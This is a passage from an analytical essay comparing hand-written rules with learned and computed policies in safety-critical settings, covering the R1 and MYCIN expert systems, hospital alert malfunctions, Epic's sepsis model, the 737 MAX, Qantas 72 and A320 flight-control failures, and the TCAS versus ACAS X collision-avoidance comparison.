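A rule base is in principle easy to extend, because each rule has conditions that determine when it applies, but R1's rules also interacted. At every step the software tested all of them and, if several fitted, generally chose the most specific. A new rule with one extra condition could therefore take over cases from an older rule that nobody had edited. McDermott found this convenient, and his team added two large capabilities with almost no change to existing rules. Bobrow and colleagues, who looked at a program four times the size, report that such interactions sometimes meant redesigning a whole set of rules to make a correction.

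The rules also became harder to read as they accumulated. The 1980 rewrite eliminated about 150 of the original 750 rules just by removing redundancy, generalising and simplifying, and McDermott expected R1 to need rewriting again. Any advantage hand-written strategies have in readability depends on somebody doing this rewriting.

DEC set up a group of 12 people to look after R1, and the people maintaining its rules needed about three months to learn the programming language. By 1986 the company had invested more than 50 person-years. Polit, who worked at DEC, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. Wright calls maintenance the most serious drawback of R1's rules and cites a DEC estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the product knowledge changed every year. If the same share of 6,000 rules changed, DEC would have been revising about fifty a week. A rule that nobody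 updated could still match its specification but be wrong about the products on sale.

DEC nevertheless considered the money well spent. By 1986 R1 was configuring over 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders, faster and more accurately than before.

### Why rule bases are brittle

R1 needed 250 rules for simple orders and another 500 for special situations. The philosophical version of this difficulty is the qualification problem, which the computer scientist John McCarthy described in *Circumscription* (1980). A rule such as "a rowing boat can carry people across a river" is true only if the boat doesn't leak, the oars are there and fit, and so on. Somebody can always think of another condition. Whoever writes the rule has to stop somewhere, and the program treats any condition they left out as normal.

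Expert systems were brittle, meaning that they worked well on familiar cases but could fail badly just outside them. MYCIN was brittle because its rules could only name organisms on a fixed list. If a patient had a bacterium that wasn't on the list, rules that matched its stain and shape would still add certainty to the listed organisms. Ten matching rules worth only 0.3 each would raise the certainty of a wrong answer to 0.97. A low certainty factor meant that the evidence for a listed organism was weak, and MYCIN had no measure of how likely it was that the case lay outside its rules. Shortliffe, who developed MYCIN, called it a "dubious assumption" that the program's parameters covered everything clinically relevant.

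Bobrow and colleagues found the same gap in other expert systems, whose rules often don't state their limits. MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases without any model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a drug cures it. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that only such models can justify the rules. Without them, a maintainer can read what a rule does and still not know when it stops being true.

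According to McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration long before the course ended. McCarthy added that a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

Douglas Lenat, another AI researcher, blamed expert systems' failures on a lack of general knowledge. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd argued in *CYC* (1986) that people fall back on common sense or an analogy when their training doesn't cover a case, and that an expert system has neither. Lenat often gave the example of a skin-disease program that diagnosed measles when given details of a rusty car. His remedy was to write down common sense too, in a vast hand-built knowledge base called Cyc. That would give a program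 more to fall back on, but the qualification problem applies to common-sense rules as well.

Learned policies have the same problem. A classifier trained on the same list of organisms would also have to pick one of them, possibly with high confidence. The hand-written system has a modest advantage because somebody can read the list and see what is missing.

### Hospital alerts that stopped without warning

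Written rules are still common in medicine, mostly as reminders and warnings inside electronic health records. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Adam Wright and colleagues investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

One rule reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It began to fail after somebody changed the drug's internal code in another system and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the reminders dwindled rather than stopping at once, and the fault lasted roughly three years. A reminder to screen young children for lead also stopped, because somebody accidentally edited the rule.

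The other two malfunctions produced unwanted alerts. A software upgrade triggered many spurious ones, and a fault in an outside drug-classification system produced suggestions to start aspirin or a similar drug for patients already taking one. Doctors could at least see these alerts and dismiss them.

In both the amiodarone and Knight faults, a change elsewhere disconnected a written rule from something it relied on, and nobody retested the rule. Knight's router then sent too many orders, and the loss was obvious within minutes. The hospital's rule did nothing, which looks the same as when no patient needs a test. Such faults are probably common. In a small survey by Wright's team, 93 per cent of the chief medical information officers who responded had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw them at least once a year.

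The study tracked alerts, not patients' health, so the harm is unknown. It may have been small, since many doctors would have ordered the thyroid test anyway, but hospitals rarely trace a missed test back to software.

### A learned counterpart: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save lives. Epic, a large American supplier of health records software, offered hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had fitted the model to past patients' records, and each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert, so the policy combined a learned score with a hand-written threshold.

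*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent in its own documents.

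At the threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. About seven in eight flagged stays were false alarms. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7 per cent of the sepsis cases. That figure is the best guide to what the model could have added to the doctors' judgement.

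These figures describe the model before 2022, when Epic overhauled it and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. Training on local patients addresses the distribution shift between the hospitals that supplied the original data and those that bought the software.

Outsiders found the learned model's weakness by comparing its scores with what happened to thousands of patients, and reading the model's formula would not have revealed it. The same kind of monitoring would have helped with the amiodarone rule, even though anyone could read that rule. Comparing the number of patients on the drug with the number of reminders sent would have shown the gap. A missed case of sepsis can kill within days, while a missed thyroid test usually leaves time to catch the problem later. That difference in severity comes from the diseases, so it does not count in favour of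 written rules.

### How much the human check achieved

The strongest evidence that review kept harm small comes from R1. The person supervising it had done the same job by hand, received a complete diagram for each order and could reject it before assembly began. R1 got perhaps a quarter of orders wrong in 1980, so DEC could hardly have relied on the rules alone. In McCarthy's cholera example, the patient would also survive only because the doctor had knowledge that the program lacked.

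Review is weaker when most warnings are false. A doctor who has checked seven healthy patients has some reason to hurry past the eighth alert, much as Citigroup's trader overrode a long list of warnings at once. Review also can't help when no alert appears. Doctors received no alert for the patients on amiodarone or the 1,709 sepsis cases the model missed, so those patients' safety depended on whether a doctor thought of the problem unprompted.

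## What do autopilots and flight-control software show?

Pilots can't check flight software the way R1's supervisor checked its diagrams. On many modern airliners, computers adjust the control surfaces many times a second according to written control laws, formulas that turn the pilot's inputs and sensor readings into commands. An autopilot sets targets for these laws, such as a steady altitude.

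Jets that fly this way have had fewer than one fatal accident per ten million flights over recent ten-year periods, according to Airbus's published accident statistics, a lower rate than the previous generation of jets. After an accident in 2008, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau examined flight-control software and found no clear evidence that it had fallen short of appropriate safety levels, but added that nobody had studied the question systematically.

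### What surrounds the code

Regulators in Europe and the United States accept software developed under DO-178C, a 2011 standard that requires more checking when a failure could do more harm.

| Level | Worst effect if the software fails | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
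| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

At Level A, developers must trace all the code to requirements and test it against them. They must also show that every condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome on its own. Tracing the code would probably have exposed Power Peg, the disused function on Knight Capital's servers, because it matched no current requirement.

Certification rules separately limit hazardous effects to about once in ten million flight hours and catastrophic ones to about once in a billion. DO-178C doesn't assign the code a failure rate, since no practical amount of testing could demonstrate one that low. It mainly covers whether the code meets its requirements, while another standard, ARP4754, covers whether the requirements are right.

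The aircraft also carries spare computers. The A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), three computers for the spoilers and elevators, and two that mainly handle the rudder, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer*. Spares protect against a broken chip, but Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp explain in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that identical software can fail in every copy at once. Airbus therefore used different designs for the first two groups. But in an experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), programs written separately from one specification failed together more often than chance would predict.

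If too many sensors or computers fail, an Airbus reverts to simpler control laws with fewer built-in protections, leaving more for the pilots to do. This fallback can go wrong. In June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an A330. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft reverted to a law without stall protection. The pilots kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

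### The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large. To compensate, Boeing added a written rule, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control column, but it would start again five seconds after the pilot released them if the measured angle was still too high.

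The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had misaligned it. The captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, the sensor reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, and 157 people died in the crash. Comparing the two sensors' readings would have been enough to block MCAS on both flights.

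MCAS did what Boeing specified, so the error was in the specification. Boeing first designed it for high-speed manoeuvres, with a limit of 0.6 degrees and a second trigger based on g-force. It later extended the rule to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the second trigger. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, one step below hazardous, because it assumed pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's simulator tests moved the tail but did not set off the false warnings that a bad sensor produces.

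That assumption was sometimes correct. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, cut power to the trim motor and landed safely.

The MAX software also had an implementation error. Boeing's requirements called for a warning on every MAX when the two sensors disagreed, but the delivered software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and put off the fix. Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash.

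After the first MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet, if left uncorrected, would have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. It still allowed the MAX to keep flying, with new instructions for pilots, while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators grounded the fleet after the second crash, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. The repaired MCAS compares both sensors and switches off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle rises, and it can never push the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up.

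### Qantas flight 72

The Airbus A330 had more protection against bad sensor data, and its failure was much rarer. Three units supplied the flight-control computers with the angle of attack. The computers normally averaged the first two readings and compared all three for consistency. If either of the first two differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. They then took a new reading, because Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that an old value was safe to use during a manoeuvre. If a second false spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could accept it as a real reading.

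This happened on 7 October 2008, at 37,000 feet on the way from Singapore to Perth. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), one unit began sending spikes, probably because its processor was attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. Two minutes later the computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

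A hardware fault triggered the accident, but the flaw in the filter was a specification error. Airbus had written the requirements in a graphical language with strict rules, which reduced the chance of mistakes in turning them into code. It had tested the system in simulators, on a ground rig and in flight, and its final safety assessment was more than 2,000 pages long.

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing another problem. The A330's first filter, copied from the A320, had no 1.2-second memory. A test flight in December 1991 showed that it could reject a correct sensor when two others were temporarily wrong, so Airbus redesigned it. The company simulated and tested the new version, considered spikes from a single unit, and concluded that the filter could handle them. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights but had never seen more than a few on one flight. European regulators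 told the ATSB that they would not normally have examined such a change closely.

The A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only known case in which the flaw had pushed the nose down. That rate is within the limit for a hazardous effect. But Airbus had set a stricter target of one in a billion hours, and an aircraft that met it would have had less than a 3 per cent chance of even one such event in 28 million hours. The low figure in the safety assessment came from estimating how often two units would fail together, but on flight 72 only one failed.

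Within eight days, Airbus gave pilots a procedure for switching off a faulty unit, and it later revised the procedure twice. Qantas's A330s had new software by November 2009. According to the ATSB (2011), the new filter has no 1.2-second memory and ignores a unit for the rest of the flight if its readings keep jumping. By the end of 2011, regulators had certified the corrected software for all but one A330 and A340 model.

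### JetBlue flight 1230 and the A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, the nose of a JetBlue A320 dropped while the plane was cruising at 35,000 feet between Cancún and Newark. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary note from the French investigation agency BEA, says the drop lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened as control switched from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to the other. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial index of US investigation records, lists an altitude loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries.

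Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls in aircraft with a recent version of the ELAC, called L104. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. The problem potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to return these aircraft to the previous version, L103+, before their next passenger flight.

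The National (2025) reported that about two-thirds of the aircraft needed only the older software, while hundreds might need new hardware and weeks out of service. The work went faster, and by 1 December, three days after the order, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting, according to Airbus (2025).

Investigators have not established the cause. The NTSB's account mentions a concern with the ELAC's software design. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) still called an ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". It warned that such a movement could, in the worst case, overload the aircraft's structure.

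Outside specialists have offered explanations. The safety researcher Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggested that L104's hardware might be more sensitive to particles, or that its software might contain a new action that a corrupted value could trigger. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects a new function that the other computing channel didn't cross-check, though he calls this a guess. Daniels helped write DO-178C and once worked on landing-gear software that kept three copies of every critical value so that it could detect and repair a corrupted one.

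If a particle did flip a bit, the event began as a hardware fault. The software error would be one of specification if nobody had required protection for the new function, or of implementation if the programmers had left out required protection. Bit flips can affect correct code, and they could also affect a neural network's parameters, which would be stored in the same kind of memory.

All three failures involved software meant to make the aircraft safer. MCAS was designed to correct handling near a stall, and the A330's filter was designed to keep out bad data. The suspect A320 update was intended to protect against loss of control, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

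### Do most software accidents start with the requirements?

The ATSB reported widespread agreement that when software contributes to an accident, the flaw is usually in the requirements rather than the coding. It cited the researchers Nancy Leveson and Robyn Lutz.

Lutz (1993) studied errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, and counted 87 safety-related errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. She traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the process that allowed the mistake (summarised in acolyer's 2017 blog post, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*).

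Lutz's figures support a weaker claim than people usually draw from them. In the largest group, about 102 of the 209 errors (52 per cent of Voyager's and 47 per cent of Galileo's), the software had a required function but performed it incorrectly. Strictly speaking, these are implementation errors. But Lutz found that they happened mainly because developers had misunderstood the requirements or nobody had written them down. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements. Mistakes about how the software should interact with other components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams.

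The errors were also found during integration and system testing, the last stages before launch. Programmers would already have caught many simple slips by then, so such slips are probably underrepresented in the sample. The claim is also about accidents, but these were errors that testing caught.

*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a NASA study by Prokop, comes closer to testing the claim. It classifies 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, mostly in spaceflight, that caused deaths, losses or near misses. Extra code to handle an unforeseen situation could have prevented 22 of them. Only ten were traditional programming errors. The software produced a wrong output in 85 per cent of cases and no output in the rest, so a monitor that only checks whether a computer is still running would miss most failures.

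The ten programming errors in Prokop's table caused an even smaller share of the deaths, 33 of 403. Of those 33, 28 were soldiers who died when a rounding error caused a Patriot missile to miss its target. The 737 MAX accounts for 346 of the 403 deaths, so this comparison depends heavily on one design.

Some of the classifications are debatable. Prokop put both the MAX and Qantas 72 among the nine problems that could not reasonably have been foreseen. That is plausible for Qantas 72, which involved two spikes exactly 1.2 seconds apart, but much harder to accept for the MAX, because angle-of-attack sensors were known to fail and the aircraft already carried a second one. Lutz had also recommended in 1993 that requirements include checks on input data.

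Leveson found that several spacecraft accident reports blamed the software but never investigated how it had been developed. For those accidents, nobody can say with much confidence whether the fault began in the requirements or the programming. Still, the available counts agree, and both MCAS and Qantas 72 fit the pattern.

### One mistake on every aircraft, and one repair

If most serious errors come from the requirements, checking the code against those requirements won't catch them. A wrong assumption in the requirements will then affect every aircraft in the fleet whenever the conditions for it arise. How often that happens depends on which inputs trigger the error. The A330's filter failed only when one unit sent spikes at a particular interval, and investigators knew of three cases of that kind of sensor fault in 128 million hours of operation. MCAS could activate wrongly when only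 one sensor read too high, and it contributed to two crashes in less than five months.

A written rule makes the cause of a failure easier to find. Investigators could identify the 1.2-second memory, work out which inputs would make it fail, and check whether other Airbus models used it. The A320 and A380 did not. Airbus then reviewed how the A330 handled other measurements and found several weaker versions of the same problem.

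Repairs can spread as widely as mistakes, but their speed varied. Repairs to the A320 fleet were nearly finished in three days because an earlier software version, L103+, was available. Reverting to earlier software is not always safe, as Knight's failed repair showed, but L103+ was a complete version that EASA had named as serviceable. The MAX had no earlier version of MCAS to return to, and the second crash happened before Boeing had finished the new one.

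A fleet flying on a learned policy would also share one set of parameters, so every aircraft would have the same mistakes and could receive the same fixes. But retraining the policy to correct one response can change others, so engineers would have to recheck more than they would after a small edit to a written rule.

### Learned flight control and its rules

Airlines' good safety record can't show that written rules are safer than learned ones, because no comparable fleet flies on learned control. It shows that written control laws can be very safe when combined with spare computers, trained pilots, maintenance and a system for investigating accidents. Comparing newer aircraft with older ones doesn't help, because they differ in many ways besides software and the older ones didn't fly on learned policies either. The Boeing 737 MAX had most of the same safeguards, and its record was far worse.

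Learned controllers have flown, but mainly in research and military aircraft. In 2023 the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA used machine-learning agents to fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were on board and could take over. Civil aviation has mostly used machine learning for computer vision. In 2020 Airbus completed a series of test flights in which an A350 took off and landed using image recognition, while hand-written control laws still determined how the controls moved.

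DO-178C, the certification standard for airborne software, is poorly suited to neural networks. The code that runs a network is short, mostly multiplication and addition, and could pass every test the standard requires. But the network's behaviour comes from its parameters, and engineers cannot trace an individual parameter to a requirement such as "do not stall".

EASA's approach to machine learning is a process it calls learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the function will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and verify both the trained model and the software that runs it. EASA's 2024 concept paper gives guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them, but it doesn't cover more autonomous systems or any that keep learning in service. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed proposal for trustworthy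 AI in aviation.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap is similarly incremental. It separates systems whose parameters are fixed before use from those that continue to learn, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap is not a certification standard, and neither agency wrote its early guidance for a learned replacement for an airliner's main control laws. Aviation has gone further with computed policies such as the collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

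## What changed when computed logic replaced written rules in collision avoidance?

Since the 1990s large airliners have carried TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system that runs on written rules. Its intended replacement, ACAS Xa, uses a table that an optimiser computed. Both systems take the same inputs and choose from the same set of instructions for pilots, so engineers can test them in the same simulator on the same encounters. Such a direct comparison between a written strategy and its successor is rare.

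Both systems work in roughly the last minute before a possible collision, after airspace design and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. They warn pilots about nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, issue a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or level off. Testers mostly count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. A collision would be just as deadly under either system, so the comparison is mainly about how often each one fails.

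### How TCAS II chooses an advisory

TCAS extends both aircraft's current paths in straight lines. If the time to the closest point and the predicted miss distance both fall below set thresholds, it alerts the pilots. To choose a resolution advisory, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates steadily. It picks whichever direction leaves more vertical space at the closest point. It then projects every advisory in that direction and selects the weakest one that leaves enough space.

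Katz and colleagues give an example in which the aircraft need 400 feet of separation and descending leaves more room than climbing. Neither limiting the current climb to 500 feet a minute nor stopping it would achieve that separation. Descending at 1,500 feet a minute would, so TCAS advises that rather than the stronger descent at 2,500. If both aircraft have TCAS, the one with the lower transponder address selects its direction first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", so that they move in opposite directions.

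Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both crews follow its advice.

Straight-line projections don't account for uncertain sensor readings, turning aircraft or slow pilots. The designers of TCAS added many more rules to handle these, including rules for withholding advice when a track is too uncertain and for strengthening, weakening or reversing earlier advice. The rules affect one another, so changing a single threshold can alter the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. An engineer on the ACAS X project told Rosenkrans (*ACAS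 X*, 2014) that only a small group of people really understood the TCAS pseudocode.

TCAS also alerts too often. More than 80 per cent of its alerts in US terminal areas come during normal operations. About half arise when two aircraft pass with a planned 500 feet between them and the pilots are keeping them apart by sight.

### The missing reversal at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, the controller didn't know that TCAS had alerted both crews, and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS had told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's pilot obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

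Version 7.0 of TCAS, which both aircraft carried, could reverse its advice when the original instruction stopped working, but not if the two aircraft were moving in the same vertical direction and stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. If it had reversed, TCAS would have instructed the Boeing's crew to climb. This exception was a specification error, although it mattered only because a controller and TCAS had given one crew opposite instructions. Under current procedures, pilots should follow the resolution advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

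Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, two airliners nearly collided over Japan, and the crews' last-second manoeuvres injured 100 people. EUROCONTROL's researchers found eight more cases in European airspace in the five years after Überlingen. Version 7.1 of TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, fixed the problem. It can reverse its first advisory if at least ten seconds have passed, which gives the pilot time to comply, and at least four seconds remain before the aircraft are closest. Europe made version 7.1 compulsory for new aircraft in March 2012 and for all large aircraft in December 2015, more than 13 years after the Überlingen collision.

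### How ACAS X computes its table

For ACAS X, the designers wrote a model of the problem and left the rules to an optimiser. The model is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and the cost of each outcome. Five variables describe a situation when the advice is vertical:

- the height difference between the aircraft
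- the vertical speed of the pilot's own aircraft
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the previous advisory
- the time until the aircraft are dangerously close horizontally

The actions are 16 advisories plus "clear of conflict", which means no advice. In the model, the intruder accelerates up or down at random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones, and the pilot's response time varies. In an example Rosenkrans reports, a near collision has a weight of 1 and an alert has a weight of 0.01.

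The optimiser solves the model by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment the aircraft pass and works backwards. A toy version shows one step of this. Suppose height comes in bands, a near collision means being in the intruder's band as the aircraft pass, and each second of advice costs 0.01. With one second left, an aircraft one band above the intruder has a 20 per cent chance of drifting into its band, or no chance if the pilot climbs:

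no advice: 0.2 × 1 = 0.20

climb: 0.01 + 0 × 1 = 0.01

The optimiser stores "climb" for that situation, with a cost of 0.01. An aircraft two bands above can't reach the intruder's band in one second, so it needs no advice and its cost is 0. Now go back one more second, to an aircraft two bands above with two seconds left. It has a 20 per cent chance of drifting down one band, where the best available action costs 0.01:

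no advice yet: 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.002

climb now: at least 0.01

Waiting is the better choice because the system can still, a second later, tell the pilot to climb. TCAS's projections compare fixed plans and don't account for the chance to change the advice later. Real pilots need several seconds to respond, so the real table has to alert much sooner than this one, though it still often alerts later than TCAS.

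In flight, ACAS X looks up the current situation in the finished table and picks the action with the lowest expected penalty. Its sensors are imperfect, so the tracking software supplies several possible situations, each with a weight. For example, one situation might have a weight of 0.7, with penalties of 0.02 for no advice and 0.03 for levelling off, and another a weight of 0.3, with penalties of 0.40 and 0.05. The weighted totals are 0.134 for no advice and 0.036 for levelling off, so the pilot hears "level off". A system that considered only the more likely situation would have given no advice. TCAS works from a single estimate of each aircraft's position and speed.

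The ACAS X table is too large for anyone to review entry by entry. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues counted 29,212,664 regions in one version. They worked out mathematically where each advisory is safe if the intruder flies straight, and found that some of the table's advice conflicted with the result. Engineers can also plot slices of the table. One plot shows that when two level aircraft approach head-on with 500 feet between them, TCAS always alerts and ACAS X never does.

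The ACAS X policy is computed from a hand-written model and cost function, so its results are better evidence about optimisation than about learning from data. Researchers have tried deep reinforcement learning on the same problem, but Katz and colleagues say such methods are often brittle and need careful tuning. Others have compressed the ACAS X table into neural networks, which became an early test case for neural network verification.

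### How much safer it was in simulation

The published gains vary a lot. Holland and colleagues tested the ninth tuned version of ACAS X in 2013. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports later results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop the system. The *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (EUROCONTROL, 2022) covers a newer version, using simulations equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours in Europe.

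| Comparison with TCAS | Encounters | Safety improvement | Reduction in alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holland and colleagues | US model for safety; recorded encounters for alerts | 59% | 59% |
| Lee and colleagues | 6.0 million from the US model | 20% | |
| Lee and colleagues | 75.2 million in a set called SAVAL | 17% | |
| Lee and colleagues | 100,000 in a set called SA01 | 54% | |
| Lee and colleagues | 293,101 recorded in the US | | 52% |
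| EUROCONTROL | European, both pilots follow the advice | 16–24% | About 60% |
| EUROCONTROL | European, one pilot does not | About 47% | |

The fall from 59 to 20 per cent on US encounters is striking, because both studies used the same Lincoln Laboratory model, built from nine months of radar data. Changes to the logic and the simulated conditions over those years probably explain it. The studies' different measures can't, because Holland and colleagues divided each system's probability of a near collision by the probability with no system, which doesn't change the percentage difference between the systems. In 2014 the project engineer told Rosenkrans the figure was 40 to 60 per cent for a version in between. For ordinary encounters, about 20 per cent is the better-supported figure, since EUROCONTROL got a similar result with a later version and different traffic.

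The gain was much larger when something had already gone wrong. European safety studies also used the label SA01 for the missing-reversal problem, so the SA01 set probably concentrates on encounters like Überlingen. The near-collision rate under TCAS in that set was about a hundred times that of the other sets. EUROCONTROL's 47 per cent is for encounters in which one pilot ignores the advice, as the Tupolev's pilot did. Both comparisons were with TCAS version 7.1, which already had the improved reversal rule. The computed table probably works better when somebody does something unexpected because it was computed for unpredictable pilots and intruders.

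The figures for alerts also need care. Holland and colleagues give 59 per cent in their abstract and summary table but 50 per cent in the text. Their recorded US encounters came from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories, so they probably left out cases in which only ACAS X would have alerted. EUROCONTROL avoided that bias by choosing recorded encounters in which either system would have alerted, and still found a large reduction. The reduction matters for safety as well as convenience, because pilots who get many needless alerts may come to distrust the real ones.

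Kochenderfer, who has argued that computed collision avoidance beats human design, helped to develop ACAS X and is a co-author of the papers by Holland, Lee and Katz and their colleagues. EUROCONTROL's validation is more independent, although it adapted the Lincoln Laboratory encounter model, and it lists several areas where TCAS did better:

- TCAS was slightly safer between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system.
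- It issued resolution advisories in 97 per cent of very close encounters, against 85 per cent for ACAS X. The encounters without one involved very slow convergence, and the safety simulations showed no harm from the omission.
- It caused fewer altitude changes of more than 300 feet.
- In encounters with an aircraft that had no such system, it failed to warn of nearby traffic at least five seconds before a resolution advisory 71 times, against 104 for ACAS X.

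### Encounters in which only one system failed

Averages can hide situations that the new system handles worse than the old one. Lee and colleagues searched for these with a method called differential stress testing. They ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X on both aircraft and one with TCAS on both. Each encounter began identically in the two simulators, and the same random numbers drove the pilots' manoeuvres. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then chose those random numbers to make one system fail and the other succeed. Its score had three parts:

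- for the system under test, a bonus for a near collision or, failing that, a penalty equal to the miss distance
- for the other system, the same terms with the signs reversed
- the logarithm of how likely the flight paths were, so that the search favoured plausible failures

Plain random simulation is poor at finding such cases. In a separate trial on ACAS X alone, it found no near collisions, while the guided search found many in the same computing time.

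The researchers started from 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each, for a total of 27,000. They then swapped the systems and repeated the search.

| System that failed | Paths with a near collision | Starting encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X only | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS only | 39 | 22 |

In one of the ACAS X failures, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both pilots to level off, but the simulated pilots took five seconds to react, in which time the vertical separation could change by 700 feet, and the aircraft crossed in altitude. ACAS X then strengthened its advice in the original direction, which now brought them back together. In the same encounter, TCAS gave no advice and the aircraft passed safely, so ACAS X caused this near collision. Lee and colleagues link such cases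 to its tendency to alert late, which reduces needless alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

In one of the TCAS failures, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issued its first advice just as they crossed in altitude, so obeying it brought them closer. It then reversed the advice, but the pilots took three seconds to respond, and by then the aircraft had crossed again. Following the reversed advice made them cross a third time, resulting in a near collision. In the same encounter, ACAS X advised crossing slightly earlier and did not change its advice.

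Some of the difference in the second encounter may come from tracking. Both systems receive the intruder's altitude in steps of 25 feet and must estimate its vertical speed. ACAS X uses a better filter for this, and Lee and colleagues think the filter may have been a key reason ACAS X alerted earlier. Using a new filter with the old written rules might have produced part of the same gain. Holland and colleagues attribute their 2013 results entirely to tuning the logic.

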